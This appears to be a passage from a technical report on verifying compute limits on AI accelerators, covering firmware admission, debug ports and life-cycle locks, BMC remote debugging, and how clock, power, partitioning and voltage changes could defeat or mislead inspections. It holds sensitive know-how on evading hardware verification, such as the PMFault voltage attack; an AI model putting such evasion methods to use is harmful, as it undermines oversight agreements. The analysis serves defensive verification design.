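The BMC may have a version check too, but an administrator can turn it off. The B200 guide has a chapter on forcing a downgrade, which starts by setting a flag on the BMC. On the switch tray, the basic Redfish update command ignores version checks. Skipping these checks should not defeat the root of trust, since NVIDIA defines the minimum security version as the lowest that can be installed, but the B200 guide does not cover what happens when a forced downgrade conflicts with that minimum.

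Operators need downgrades because new firmware sometimes causes faults. NVIDIA's *NVLink Switch Firmware Upgrade* lists reinstalling the older bundle as a normal way to recover. A ban on all downgrades would be simple to enforce, but it would take away a repair that operators rely on.

### Why a valid signature is not enough

Whether a policy permits a firmware image depends on facts that the manufacturer's signature doesn't record, such as which versions the parties to an agreement have reviewed and which machines they approved them for.

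Suppose the parties approve one version of a GPU's firmware. A month later, the manufacturer releases another that changes how the GPU enforces its power limit. The new image has a valid signature and a sufficiently high security version, so the GPU accepts it, although nobody outside the company has reviewed it. If installing it also raises the minimum security version the GPU stores, rollback protection prevents the operator from restoring the approved version and so keeps the machine out of compliance.

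| Image | Signature check | Rollback check | Policy that lists approved images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Altered, with no valid signature | Rejects | Not reached | Rejects |
| Old release below the minimum | Accepts | Rejects | Rejects, unless still listed |
| Old release above the minimum, no longer approved | Accepts | Accepts | Rejects |
| New release that the parties have not reviewed | Accepts | Accepts | Rejects |
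| Same version number, different features, not approved | Accepts | Accepts | Rejects |
| Approved release above the minimum | Accepts | Accepts | Accepts |

A vendor could realistically release a genuine firmware image with the wrong features. In 2021, NVIDIA limited how fast its GeForce RTX 3060 graphics card could mine the cryptocurrency Ethereum, then accidentally released a driver that removed the limit on some systems. This was a driver, not firmware for a data-centre GPU, but a check on the software's origin would have accepted it.

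Legitimate firmware also varies between systems built on the same chips. NVIDIA warns that the packages for its DGX SuperPOD GB200 clusters differ from those for the reference GB200 design. Approving firmware by manufacturer and version number would therefore be too vague. A policy would have to approve an exact image, identified by its hash, for a particular type of machine.

Keeping such a list current would take substantial work. Between B200 releases 25.02.6 and 25.04.1, NVIDIA changed the firmware for the GPU, board controller, FPGA, external roots of trust, switches and link chips. The parties would have to review all six or leave operators without the fixes. Some updates also need an intermediate image. A B200 GPU with very early firmware can't be updated directly to the newest version because the data structures are incompatible, so the operator first installs a transition package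 and restarts. The list would have to include that package as well, or the operator couldn't install the newest version on those GPUs.

A firmware signature does not cover everything that affects the device's behaviour. The BMC and the HMC keep writable data in separate memories, and the GB200's host processors have writable flash. Two machines could pass the same signature checks but have different settings stored there. Operators must erase all of this storage after debugging with NVIDIA's special access tokens.

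### Recovery images, the factory and the flash chip

An admission scheme that checked only ordinary updates would miss several other ways to load firmware, including recovery images. A device that cannot start normally may load a simpler image that its manufacturer keeps for repairs. NVIDIA's GB200 guide includes a package labelled both "recovery" and "prod-signed", which presumably means that it carries a production signature. In the guide's example, the package's firmware for the external roots of trust is older than the installed version, and its GPU images use a different numbering scheme. The package could be harmless, but a policy would have to list it separately because approving the current release would not cover it.

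The BMC on NVIDIA's BlueField cards also has a "golden image", a term that usually means a known-good backup. NVIDIA's *Document Revision History* lists new instructions for first loading this image and for reading its version. Reading the version is useful to an inspector, who would otherwise see only the firmware in normal use.

Both firmware guides also show packages labelled "dbg-signed", including one that installs successfully on a B200 motherboard tray. The label suggests a signature meant for debugging, but the guides don't explain how these packages differ or which machines accept them. One of the example systems is called "DGX_SYSTEM_LAB_1", so the examples may come from NVIDIA's laboratories. An auditor would want to check whether a production machine accepts debug-signed firmware and what that firmware allows.

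Firmware can also enter from the host. The CEC1736 update in Dell's article runs under the host's operating system and changes the firmware of the H100's root of trust over PCIe. It failed on servers where the host's Secure Boot was on, because Linux then restricts direct access to PCI devices, and Dell solved this by turning that protection off. An interlock on the host link could at least observe such an update. The GB200's switch tray has an in-band update policy setting, which is on in NVIDIA's sample, so operators may be able to disable host updates on some components.

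The factory installs the first firmware before any owner or inspector has seen the machine. It also sets the initial keys, the minimum firmware version and the device's identity, which every later check relies on. If the factory loaded an unapproved but properly signed image, Secure Boot would accept it, and an admission scheme that began at delivery would have no record of the installation. An inspector could check the installed versions before the machine's first use, provided the component reporting them was trustworthy.

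Someone with physical access could bypass the BMC by writing to a flash chip directly or swapping the chip. Secure Boot limits what they would gain, because the root of trust checks the contents again at the next start and rejects an altered image. It would still accept an older signed image that meets the minimum version, and the BMC's update log would have no entry for the change. A mediator that checked every package sent to the BMC would miss it too, so the policy check would have to happen both when a package arrives and when the device starts. Components without a boot-time signature check would be more exposed. A secure enclosure around the board could detect or deter this kind of access.

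### Can anyone except the manufacturer add a required approval?

NVIDIA's public guides for the DGX B200 and GB200 describe no way for an outside party to add a required approval for GPU firmware. The operator supplies a password and a firmware package, and the hardware checks the package against NVIDIA's rules. The closest existing technology gives the device's owner a second role.

The Open Compute Project has specified a process called Device Ownership Transfer, in which a buyer installs its own public key, the Code Authentication Key (CAK), in the device's root of trust. The device then runs only firmware that the buyer has signed. Another key, the Locking Authorization Key (LAK), locks the CAK in place. Unlocking it requires a signed response to a number that the device has just generated, which stops someone from reusing an old authorisation.

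Owners want a key they can install and later remove because they resell and reuse hardware. *Device Ownership Transfer*, published by CHIPS Alliance, explains that a key burned into fuses is secure but permanently ties the hardware to one owner. CHIPS Alliance also hosts Caliptra, an open-source root of trust for data-centre chips.

NVIDIA's products show signs of the same feature. In one sample response in the switch tray's manual, the root of trust for an NVLink switch offers commands named CAKInstall, CAKLock and DOTTokenInstall. The names match the Open Compute Project's terms, though the manual doesn't explain them. The sample uses an older version of the Redfish data format than other samples in the manual, so current firmware may differ. The B200 and GB200 guides' instructions for updating GPUs don't include these switch commands.

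OpenTitan, an open-source design for a root-of-trust chip, separates the two roles more fully. Its *Ownership Transfer* gives the owner a key that verifies the owner's first boot stage. The chip's creator can endorse a new owner but cannot unlock a chip that the current owner has locked. Manufacturers can therefore build a root of trust whose controls they cannot override alone.

For an international agreement, though, an approval key held by the owner would be no safeguard. An inspectorate or a group of states would have to hold both that key and the key that unlocks it, and the owner must not be able to remove either. Resale would then require the key holder's cooperation.

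The hardware would also have to require both signatures on the same image. Jetson Thor has 16 keys but accepts firmware signed with any one of them, so adding another party's key would let that party approve firmware but not veto it. Replacing the manufacturer's key with the inspectorate's would give the inspectorate a veto, but it would then have to sign every security fix itself.

The switch tray's roots of trust have commands for revoking keys and raising the minimum version. A party that controlled those commands could block some older images, but only in batches, and could not block a new release that NVIDIA had signed with a key still in use. For attestation, as of March 2026, NVIDIA loads its external roots of trust with certificates that lead back to its own root certificate and does not support alternatives from anyone else.

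## What do JTAG and other debug ports expose?

Secure Boot checks firmware as a chip loads it. An open debug port can give access to the chip after that check, including the memory that holds the running firmware. Manufacturers need these ports to test chips at the factory and to find out why some fail later. They commonly close the ports before shipping, but some can be reopened, sometimes remotely.

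### How JTAG works

JTAG, the most common debug port, is named after the Joint Test Action Group, which formed in 1985 to find a way to test assembled circuit boards. Many connections on a crowded board are too small or too well hidden for a test probe, so the group put test circuits inside the chips. The IEEE, an engineering standards body, adopted this method in 1990.

The JTAG port has four required wires, one each for the clock signal, mode selection, data in and data out. An optional fifth wire resets the test circuits. The test access port (TAP) controller is a small circuit inside the chip with 16 states. At each clock tick, it changes state or stays in the same one, depending on the bit on the mode wire.

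A tester first loads an instruction, which connects one of the chip's data registers between the data-in and data-out wires. The data register is a shift register, a row of one-bit cells whose contents move one place per clock tick. The chip copies its current values into the row, and the tester shifts them out while shifting new values in. The chip then applies the new values. Several chips can share one port if each chip's data-out wire connects to the next chip's data-in wire.

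A board tester uses a register with a cell beside each pin. It sets a pin on one chip and reads the pin it connects to, and a wrong value reveals a bad solder joint. Factories use the same method inside the chip. A test mode joins the flip-flops (one-bit stores that hold the chip's working state) into long chains, so a tester can read or replace their contents. Reading a chain of 100,000 flip-flops takes 100,000 clock cycles, or 10 milliseconds at 10 MHz.

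Processor designers later connected debugging circuits to the same port. An engineer can use them to halt a processor, run it one instruction at a time, and read or write its registers and memory. These functions do not depend on the software running on the processor, which is why engineers use JTAG on machines that have crashed.

The port is slow, moving at most 1.25 megabytes a second at 10 MHz. Copying the 80 gigabytes of memory on an H100 would take about 18 hours, even if the port could reach all of it without overhead. But the port is fast enough to change a limit, as a sideband bus is.

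### Why debug access lies beneath a program check

An interlock checks a kernel on its way into the accelerator. Someone with full debug access could alter the kernel once it is in memory, or alter the firmware that schedules it, and the interlock's log would still show the approved hash. Recomputing a sample of the results could catch changed arithmetic, but not the copying of a secret key.

Firmware protections may not stop an attacker who uses an open debug port. *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs* (Nertney and Mandakolathur, 2025) states that hardware in these GPUs prevents anyone from modifying firmware between loading and the next reset, but it does not address this case. A port that exposed the chip's signing keys would be worse, because anyone who copied the keys could forge the chip's attestation reports.

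### Life-cycle states and fuses

Manufacturers usually tie debug access to a life-cycle state, a value stored in the chip's fuses that records its stage between manufacture and disposal. Because blown fuses cannot be restored, a chip can only move forward through these states.

Few companies publish their full scheme, but the OpenTitan project does. Its *Device Life Cycle* lists which functions the hardware enables in each state. In the table, "scan tests" means the factory tests described above, and "memory backdoor" means a path to stored data that bypasses the normal protections.

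| State | Purpose | Scan tests | Memory backdoor | Processor debug | Can the chip return to the factory for debugging? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RAW, TEST_LOCKED | Blank, or in transit between factories | Off | Off | Off | Not applicable |
| TEST_UNLOCKED | Factory testing | On | On | On | Yes |
| DEV | Software development | Off | Off | On | Yes, with a token |
| PROD | Normal use | Off | Off | Off | Yes, with a token |
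| PROD_END | Normal use | Off | Off | Off | No |
| RMA | Failure analysis | On | On | On | Already there |
| SCRAP | Disposal | Off | Off | Off | No |

A token here is a secret number that works like a password. The same token first unlocks every blank chip of a given design. If it leaked, it would expose only chips that have no identity yet, because the hardware does not store a chip's root secrets while the chip is in the RAW or test states.

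RMA stands for "return material authorization", the paperwork for sending back a faulty product. To reopen a PROD chip, the manufacturer needs a token unique to that chip, and the chip can never go back into use afterward. Before reopening it, the hardware erases the owner's code and data from flash. The hardware also uses the life-cycle state to calculate the chip's keys, so the reopened chip can't recreate the keys it had in service.

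### Permanent closure or a signed unlock

In OpenTitan's PROD_END state, nobody can reopen the debug port, barring a flaw in the lock, but failure analysis is no longer possible. That is a real drawback for a data-centre accelerator, because large training runs often hit hardware faults. The alternative is to let an authorised engineer temporarily open a production chip. OpenTitan's developers considered this but left it out. It would have required limits on time and restarts, as well as a fresh challenge for each session, and an outsider could still take over the chip "without the processor being aware".

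Caliptra's designers made the opposite choice, though they reuse OpenTitan's life-cycle controller. In the factory, a password-like token unlocks debugging. According to CHIPS Alliance, the fuses hold only a hash of the token, so reading them does not reveal it. Once the chip is in production, an engineer needs a digital signature instead. CHIPS Alliance's *Caliptra Subsystem Provisioning Guide* allows up to eight debug levels with different privileges.

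Software alone cannot start an unlock, because someone has to set a hardware signal, called the debug-intent strap, before the Caliptra subsystem comes out of reset. The engineer's tool then requests an unlock level, and the chip replies with its identifier and a challenge. The tool returns both with two public keys and two signatures, one made with a conventional algorithm and one with an algorithm designed to resist quantum computers. The chip hashes the public keys, compares the result with the hash in its fuses for that level, and checks the signatures. If the hashes match and the signatures are valid, the chip raises a signal for that level.

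The company that builds Caliptra into its chip decides what the signal opens. By default, the lowest level opens the debug ports of Caliptra and the small control processor beside it, and what the other levels do depends on the rest of the chip. An outsider therefore can't tell from the open design how much of a finished accelerator a given signature would expose.

The fuses still record a production state throughout the session, so an inspector who read only the fuses could not tell a closed chip from one with an authorised debug session under way. According to the provisioning guide, the ProdEnd state allows no debug access beyond the life-cycle controller itself, but the hardware specification from CHIPS Alliance lists a debug mode for both Prod and ProdEnd. Anyone relying on ProdEnd as a permanent lock would have to check the actual chip.

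Some simpler chips store permission for debug access. On one family of Silicon Labs microcontrollers, unchangeable start-up code locks the debug ports at every reset unless it finds a valid token in flash. The ports presumably open at every reset while the token remains there.

| Arrangement | Example | Who can open the port | Effect on the chip |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permanent closure | OpenTitan, PROD_END | Nobody | No failure analysis through the port |
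| One-way factory return | OpenTitan, PROD to RMA | Holder of that chip's token | Owner's data and old keys lost, chip never returns to service |
| Signed unlock | Caliptra, Prod | Holder of the signing key, with control of the strap | Fuses still show production |
| Stored token | Silicon Labs | Holder of a valid token | Port can reopen at each restart |

### Who holds the unlocking key?

In OpenTitan, the chip's creator controls the return token. The erasure and change of keys protect the owner, because without them the creator could reopen a chip and impersonate its owner. An inspectorate worries instead that the creator and owner might cooperate. The owner would then have no reason to refuse the erasure, and the two would get a working chip with every debug function on. They couldn't make it sign reports under its old identity, so an agreement that required regular attestation from each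 registered accelerator would at least show that one was missing.

Caliptra's debug keys belong to whoever supplied the hashes that the factory wrote into the fuses. The platform owner could also have some control, because the main Caliptra specification from CHIPS Alliance lists letting the owner enable and authorise changes of life-cycle state as an objective. This is sensible for a cloud company protecting its own fleet but unhelpful if that company is being inspected.

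If the chip unlocks only when both signatures are valid, the manufacturer could hold one private key and an inspectorate the other, so that neither could open the port alone. CHIPS Alliance doesn't propose this, and splitting the keys would weaken the protection that two algorithms provide, because breaking either one would remove one party's veto. The parties would also have to agree before production, because the factory writes the hashes during manufacturing.

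A stolen debug key could be hard to revoke. Caliptra's reference fuse map has fields for revoking firmware-signing keys but none for revoking debug keys. Unless a chip maker added such a field, a thief could probably use the key on every chip that held its hash. Each unlock would still require that chip's challenge and control of its strap.

### Debugging through the BMC

A technician traditionally uses a server's debug port by plugging in a hardware probe. On some servers, the BMC can replace the probe. Electronic Specifier (2011) reported on an early commercial version of this approach from the test-tool maker ASSET InterTech. It ran in a server's management processor and accessed Intel processors through their debug port.

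Intel's At-Scale Debug connects the BMC to the processor's JTAG wires and lets it accept debug sessions over the network. According to the *Intel ASD/ACD Guide*, a tutorial for developers using OpenBMC, a remote engineer can halt the processor, set breakpoints, and read registers and memory. The guide describes this access as equivalent to physical JTAG and recommends turning it off in production. Automatic crash dumps, which save the processor's error records after a failure, can stay on, so an operator who disables remote debugging still has some diagnostic data.

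The purpose is to investigate faults that appear only in large fleets. ASSET InterTech's *At-Scale Test* describes debugging tens, hundreds or thousands of servers at once, without on-site probes or cables. Large operators took an interest, and Facebook used the company's diagram of the setup in a presentation, according to ASSET InterTech's *Facebook OpenBMC At-Scale Debug at the OCP Summit*. The wiring can be used with Arm processors as well as Intel's. Arm's *Server Base Manageability Requirements* (2021) has a section on the JTAG connection between an Arm processor and the BMC, and Arm later updated the connection requirements and security considerations.

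The software around such a port can fail even when the processor's own lock works. Intel's *security-manager*, an add-on for OpenBMC, was meant to ensure that At-Scale Debug ran only when someone had set a jumper on the board and enabled a special user account. Intel said existing OpenBMC software always started the debug server without checking either. The add-on was also meant to stop the server when the account had no password, reject IPMI credentials, and log each debug connection as a critical event. Intel didn't say how many machines ran the unchecked version. It no longer maintains the add-on and archived the code in June 2024.

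A jumper is a good defence against outside attackers on the network, but it does little to stop the server's owner, who can set the jumper, choose the account's password and control the BMC that keeps the log.

A debugger that took over the host processor could send the accelerator only the commands the host could send, and those would cross the host link, where an interlock could examine them. Such a takeover is a greater danger to schemes that trust host software, for example to report accurately what a training run is doing.

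### RShim on BlueField network cards

NVIDIA's BlueField network cards have their own processors, whose registers the host can access through an interface called RShim. According to NVIDIA's *NIC Subsystem Management*, an administrator can remotely enable or disable the host's RShim access on a BlueField-3 by sending a Redfish or IPMI command to the card's BMC. The default "privileged" preset allows this access, and the "restricted" preset removes it. Changes to the preset take effect only after a power cycle.

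This matters for the quickest version of flexHEG, in which the interlock sits on a modified network card. If its builders used a card like BlueField, the owner's host might have a debug path into the processor that does the checking. The builders would have to disable RShim and prevent the owner from turning it back on through the BMC.

### What is known about accelerators

At-Scale Debug applies to host processors and RShim to network cards. NVIDIA's public server and firmware guides do not appear to describe a BMC driving a GPU's JTAG port, but this is weak evidence about whether one can, because the out-of-band specification NVIDIA wrote for its Hopper boards is not public.

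Nertney and Mandakolathur state that JTAG is off when a GPU runs in confidential mode. They do not say whether, in ordinary mode, it is locked, open to holders of a key, or partly open. The firmware guides mention special access tokens for debugging but do not make clear what the tokens open. Their use suggests that NVIDIA prefers to reopen debug access with authentication rather than close it permanently.

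What a debug port exposes also depends on the board's layout. Under the Open Compute Project's *OAI-OAM Base Specification*, a standard for accelerator modules, all power and input-output signals pass through two 688-pin connectors. Any debug wires that followed this rule would reach the baseboard, whose designer could connect them to a socket or a management controller, or leave them unconnected.

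Other chips on the board have their own debug functions. For example, NVIDIA's B200 and GB200 trays include FPGAs. Altera's *SoC FPGA Remote Debug Example* shows how tools that normally need JTAG, including one for editing memory contents, can work over Ethernet instead. A designer has to build this function in, and NVIDIA's FPGAs may come from a company other than Altera. But the example shows that sealing the JTAG pins won't necessarily remove every debug path.

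### A weak debug lock on NVIDIA GPUs

In November 2021, NVIDIA disclosed that an internal microcontroller in its GPUs and Tegra chips had debug mechanisms with insufficient access control. A user with elevated privileges could exploit them to obtain information, according to NIST's *CVE-2021-1088 Detail* (2021), an entry in the US government's vulnerability database. The entry doesn't mention JTAG. The attack was local, so the weak point may have been a debug function that software on the machine could reach.

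Vulners, another vulnerability database, lists the flaw as affecting four generations of GPU (Maxwell, Pascal, Volta and Turing) and several Tegra chips. *CVE-2021-1088* (2021), from Spain's national cybersecurity institute, INCIBE, lists affected systems including the DGX-1 and DGX-2, NVIDIA's main AI servers before the A100. It also lists the DGX Station A100, which is odd because that system's main GPUs belong to a later generation that is missing from the Vulners list.

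NIST's entry links to NVIDIA's advisory but doesn't describe a fix. The entry places the vulnerability in the hardware, so a software update may not have removed it from chips already in use.

The databases rate the severity as medium, at 4.1 or 4.4 out of 10, partly because an attacker needs high privileges. An accelerator's owner already has those privileges, so the score understates the risk under an agreement where the owner is the one who might cheat. But the recorded impact is limited to reading information, and nothing in the entries indicates that the flaw let anyone change firmware or lift a limit.

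## Which rules would a management-path change break?

The effect of a management-path change depends on the rule and on how inspectors check it. For example, a higher clock speed breaks a limit on speed and distorts some estimates of total computation, but it does not break a rule that only approved programs may run.

Proposed rules for AI chips would allow only approved programs, cap the total operations used to train a model, cap each chip's speed, restrict a job to a fixed set of chips, or require a security mode. In the table, "breaks" means the operator can violate the rule while a check on the host link still passes. "Misleads" means inspectors observe correctly but draw the wrong conclusion. The entries are worst cases inferred from how the checks work, and nobody appears to have tested most of them on an AI accelerator.

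| Change | Approved programs only | Ceiling on total operations | Ceiling on speed | Fixed set of chips | Required security mode |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unapproved firmware or full debug access | Breaks | Breaks | Breaks | Breaks if the accelerator holds the encryption keys | Breaks |
| Higher clock or power limit | No effect | Misleads estimates based on time or energy | Breaks | Same chips, more output | No effect |
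| Power smoothing | No effect | Misleads estimates based on power | No effect | No effect | No effect |
| Partitioning switched on or off | Misleads if approval assumed isolation | Misleads if the estimate assumed part of a chip | Breaks a limit set for one partition | Misleads if the set counts partitions | Breaks if the rule requires partitioning |
| Confidential mode switched off | Misleads if the check relies on that mode | Misleads if the count relies on that mode | No effect | Breaks if that mode protects the links | Breaks |
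| Reset or power-off | No effect | May restart a count | May restore a default limit | No effect | May activate a pending change |

### Firmware and debug access

New firmware or full debug access can defeat the check completely, because either makes it possible to change a kernel after the check has approved it. Altered firmware could also keep a second program in memory and run it between approved ones.

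Petrie and Aarne would accept the submitted kernels as a true record only if the accelerator is "trusted enough to follow the input kernel instructions". Otherwise, they rely on recomputing a sample of the results, which would not catch undeclared work.

Many firmware updates would do none of this, but a host-link check could not tell which.

### A higher clock speed

A chip's peak speed is its number of processing units, multiplied by the operations each unit performs per clock cycle, multiplied by the clock speed. Pedersen, Ahn and colleagues (2026), in *Instant GPU Efficiency Visibility at Fleet Scale*, give the figures for an H100 multiplying matrices of 16-bit numbers. It has 132 units, each performing 4,096 operations per cycle, at up to 1.83 GHz:

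132 × 4,096 × 1.83 billion ≈ 989 trillion operations a second

The result matches NVIDIA's published specification. Other parts of the H100 can run at 1.98 GHz, and using that clock by mistake would make the answer about 8% too high.

Suppose the parties to an agreement admit H100s at 1.2 GHz, where the peak is about 649 trillion operations a second, and inspectors estimate total operations by multiplying that speed by the running time. If the owner then uses the BMC to restore the full 1.83 GHz clock, each chip can do 1.83 ÷ 1.2 = 1.525 times as much work in the same time, and the inspectors' estimate will be too low. After 178 days with 10,000 chips running at their peak, the inspectors would calculate a total of 10²⁶ operations, but the cluster would have performed about 1.5 × 10²⁶.

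In practice the gain would probably be smaller. When Pedersen and colleagues ran large matrix multiplications continuously on an H100, its power and temperature controls kept the clock between about 1.20 and 1.56 GHz, averaging 1.35 GHz. On that workload, the gain from lifting a 1.2 GHz limit would be about 13%. A lighter workload could run closer to the full clock, but it would usually leave the arithmetic units idle more of the time.

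Real training also runs far below peak, averaging about 20% over two weeks across a group of NVIDIA's large internal clusters. The company's researchers consider 35 to 50% healthy. Inspectors would have to assume some level of utilisation, and an error in that assumption could be larger than the error from the clock. In one job on 288 GPUs, the training software reported 54% utilisation while the hardware counters indicated 26%, because the software had miscounted the model's operations. If records can be wrong by a factor of two without any deception, a 13% change in clock speed would be hard to notice.

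### Counting the work instead of the time

A scheme that counts submitted work, for example by reading each job's size from the kernel, gets the same total at any clock speed. At peak throughput, an H100 would multiply two 16,384 × 16,384 matrices in 13.6 milliseconds at 1.2 GHz and 8.9 milliseconds at 1.83 GHz. Both runs would count as 2 × 16,384³ operations, or about 8.8 trillion.

Counting clock cycles would also work, because a faster clock produces more cycles but not more operations per cycle. Petrie and Aarne include total clock cycles among the properties a guarantee processor might measure without changing the developer's software.

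A reading of how busy the chip is would not be enough, because the share of cycles in which the matrix units are active can be the same at 1.2 GHz as at 1.83 GHz. NVIDIA's own measure multiplies that share by the clock speed. The activity counter averages over the whole interval, but the clock reading is a single sample, which NVIDIA's researchers took every 30 seconds on production jobs. They found the sampling error negligible over several minutes, but they did not test against an owner who changes the clock between samples.

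Counts of work have small errors because a GPU pads matrices to fit fixed block sizes, and so performs more operations than the mathematics requires. For large, well-aligned matrices, Pedersen and colleagues measured an average excess of 2 to 3% and a maximum of about 9%. An agreement would need to specify whether its ceiling includes the padding.

The difference between time and work also matters for licences. Petrie and Aarne discuss accelerators that stop unless they regularly receive a new licence, with either a real-time clock or a cycle counter to determine when the old one expires. Raising the clock speed lets an accelerator do more work under a licence that lasts a set number of days, but not under one that lasts a set number of cycles, because the accelerator uses up those cycles sooner.

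### Limits on speed

When a rule limits a chip's speed, raising the clock speed breaks the rule directly. An accurate count of operations and a trustworthy measure of time could reveal the violation afterwards but would not prevent it. The memory clock matters too, because the speed at which a language model generates text often depends more on how fast the chip can read its memory than on how fast it can calculate.

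A routine restart can remove a power limit. According to NVIDIA's manual for nvidia-smi, the limit for a module of several chips returns to its default when the driver unloads, so an operator who had set a lower limit would have to apply it again.

The manual also describes a peak-power setting, the EDPp multiplier. Administrators can view its current value in nvidia-smi but cannot change it there or through NVML. The setting appears to be the same as the peak-power scaling factor in NVIDIA's list of BMC commands. If so, administrators can change it through the BMC.

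### Power readings as evidence

Inspectors could use an accelerator's power consumption to estimate how much work it has done or to identify the type of work. Petrie and Aarne consider such readings hard to falsify without physical modifications. But a management command can invalidate the inspectors' conclusion even when the readings are accurate.

Lowering a power limit can mislead an inspector, as raising one can. The energy a chip uses to switch its circuits is roughly proportional to the square of the voltage, so if a tighter power cap makes a GPU lower its voltage by 10%, each operation takes about 19% less switching energy. The same energy reading then corresponds to about 23% more operations than an inspector would calculate from the old settings.

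Power smoothing causes a different error. It works partly by setting a minimum power draw. In NVIDIA's example, a 50% floor keeps a module with a 1,000-watt maximum at 500 watts or more. A lightly loaded GPU could then draw as much power as one doing substantial work.

Smoothing could also hide the patterns that distinguish one workload from another. *Exploration of LLM Workload Reliability based on di/dt Effects and Voltage Droops* (Jiang, Garrigus and colleagues, 2026) reports that running large language models causes large oscillations in GPU power. An inspector might look for these oscillations, but the smoothing controls limit how fast power can rise and fall.

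Operators have good reasons to use smoothing, so its use is not suspicious in itself. Inspectors would need to know the setting before interpreting the readings. Smoothing gradually wears out its own circuitry, so the percentage of lifetime remaining, which nvidia-smi displays, is a clue to past use.

### When partitioning changes after approval

MIG can divide an NVIDIA GPU into as many as seven partitions, each with its own share of the processing units and memory. If a developer's approved model runs in one partition and an inspectorate's monitoring program runs in another, the approval might depend on neither program being able to slow the other down or interfere with its memory.

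The owner later switches MIG off through the BMC and restarts both programs. The host-link check admits them again because their hashes still match the approved ones. The driver still gives each program its own memory addresses, but the two now compete for the same processing units, caches and memory bandwidth. Neither program has changed, but they no longer have the isolation that the parties relied on when they approved them.

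An approval might also rely on a partition's size. If inspectors count a job as using one-seventh of a GPU and it later gets the whole chip, their estimate of the job's operations could be too low by a factor of about seven. An approval based on a fixed set of chips would have the same problem if the agreement counted each partition as a separate device.

Switching MIG on can also interfere with monitoring. On a partitioned GPU, NVIDIA's nvidia-smi does not report how busy the GPU and its memory are, so a scheme that used those readings as evidence would lose them.

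### A fixed set of cooperating chips

An agreement might restrict a training job to certain accelerators so that the developer can't combine them with others into a larger system. Raising their clock speed doesn't change which accelerators the job uses, but it weakens the limit by giving the job more computing power. A thousand H100s at 1.83 GHz have the same peak output as 1,525 at 1.2 GHz.

Membership depends on which chips can exchange data. NVIDIA uses the term "clique" for a group of GPUs that can communicate over NVLink, and the members share an ID number. The GPUs get this information from NVIDIA's fabric manager software. NVIDIA's public list of BMC commands doesn't appear to include one for regrouping GPUs, but the NVLink switches have their own firmware and management controller. An inspector who treated the clique ID as proof of membership would also have to trust those components.

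Encryption would be stronger evidence. In flexHEG, each guarantee processor creates a key for its accelerator's outgoing data and gives that key only to approved recipients. An unapproved GPU connected to the same switch would receive data it could not read. Petrie and Aarne estimate that encrypting all of an H100's NVLink traffic would take computing power equal to about 3% of the chip's.

Because the keys stay outside the accelerator, this rule could still hold after a change to the accelerator's firmware. It would fail if the guarantee processor were compromised, because an attacker who extracted its keys could read or forge messages from every accelerator that had shared a key with that processor.

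### Security modes and resets

Switching off a required security mode directly breaks the rule that requires it. It can also undermine other rules if inspectors rely on the mode for evidence. For example, Petrie and Aarne consider a near-term option that uses confidential computing to sign a record of the software and data used in training. That record loses its protection if the mode is off.

Changes to memory encryption and error correction on NVIDIA's GPUs take effect only after a reboot. The nvidia-smi tool lists current and pending values separately for these settings and for MIG. As with pending firmware, an inspector would need to read both values.

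Otherwise, a reset or power cut mainly stops the machine, destroying any unsaved work. It does not make the interlock accept a forbidden program. The power supply can also send a "power brake" signal that cuts the GPU's core clock speed by at least half, which breaks no ceiling.

Resets affect a count of total operations, because flexHEG starts each new session at zero. A developer might try to split a large training run into several sessions. To prevent this, the interlock would treat a saved model as outside data, which could enter only with an auditor's explanation or after a long delay. Petrie and Aarne calculate that with a limit of 10²⁶ operations per session and a three-month delay, reaching 10²⁷ would take at least 30 months.

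### PMFault and voltage attacks on CPUs

Management access can also make a processor calculate wrongly, or destroy it. The clearest demonstration, *PMFault* (Chen and Oswald, 2023), involved server CPUs, not accelerators. It studied a widely used Supermicro motherboard whose BMC could send commands to the CPU's voltage regulator. If the voltage is too low for the clock speed, some signals do not settle before the next clock tick and the CPU produces wrong bits. The attack required administrator rights on the host or access to the BMC, but no physical access.

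The researchers lowered the voltage while the CPU computed digital signatures inside Intel SGX, which is meant to protect code and keys from the machine's operator. They ran 253 tests in about nine hours. Faults occurred in 194, and 66 of the faulty results revealed the private key. The researchers also raised the voltage, destroying two CPUs before they stopped for environmental and financial reasons. The regulator supplied up to 2.84 volts to a CPU with a specified maximum of 1.52.

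Other researchers had already shown an in-band version of this attack, in which host software lowered the voltage through a control in the processor. Intel disabled that control and let remote users verify the fix through attestation. PMFault got around the fix by using the BMC's separate connection to the voltage regulator. SGX attestation did not cover the BMC's firmware or the board's wiring, so a vulnerable server could still produce a valid attestation report.

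Chen and Oswald believe the flaw affects all of Supermicro's 11th-generation servers. They confirmed they could crash two more models by lowering the voltage. On an ASRock board, they could switch off the CPU's power but not set a chosen voltage, and someone had to cut the power at the machine to recover it.

Supermicro's 12th-generation board resisted the attack. It accepts only signed BMC firmware, filters messages to the regulator, and does not connect the regulator to the CPU's management bus. At the time, Supermicro was considering fixes for the older generation. Chen and Oswald recommend regulators with a hard-wired voltage limit and CPUs that monitor their own supply voltage. They also warn that PCIe devices such as graphics cards can share the management bus, so a card with compromised firmware might be able to attack the CPU.

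### Voltage faults on accelerators

Researchers had already caused similar faults on GPUs, but through the driver. In *Lightning*, Qiu, Sun and colleagues (2021) briefly changed the voltage and clock of three commodity NVIDIA GPUs while the GPUs ran small image-recognition networks. In a test on one of the GPUs, faults at random moments reduced accuracy by only 1.9 to 6.8%, while faults aimed at the most sensitive calculations reduced it by 64.5% on average.

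Checking the range of each setting separately might not prevent such faults because, as Qiu and colleagues point out, a permitted high clock speed can be unsafe at a permitted low voltage. More recently, NVIDIA has documented a clock adjustment for its Rubin GPUs that accepts only negative values, so it can only lower the clock at a given voltage. This makes faults less likely.

Later results suggest that ordinary undervolting may do little harm. In *Faults That Fortify* (August 2026), a GPU repeated a multiplication a billion times at the lowest stable voltage its hardware supported. The errors were so small that a trained network had nearly the same accuracy as at normal voltage. A deliberate attack is also hard to time. *Do Not Trust Power Management* (2024), a survey of such attacks on CPUs, notes that voltage regulators respond slowly and each device behaves differently.

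Larger errors could still go unnoticed. *The Anatomy of Silent Data Corruption* (Tung, Huang and colleagues, 2026) simulated hardware defects in a data-centre GPU and found that only about 1% of the silent errors produced an infinity or an invalid number, which software can easily recognise as wrong.

Programs can cause some memory faults without management access. *GPUThor* (2026) describes programs that flip bits in a GPU's memory by repeatedly accessing nearby rows. On an A6000, a workstation GPU, these programs caused about one uncorrectable error an hour with error correction on, and each error stopped every program on the GPU. An admission check could at least examine such a program before it ran. If the owner had switched error correction off through the BMC, the same faults might corrupt data without stopping any programs.

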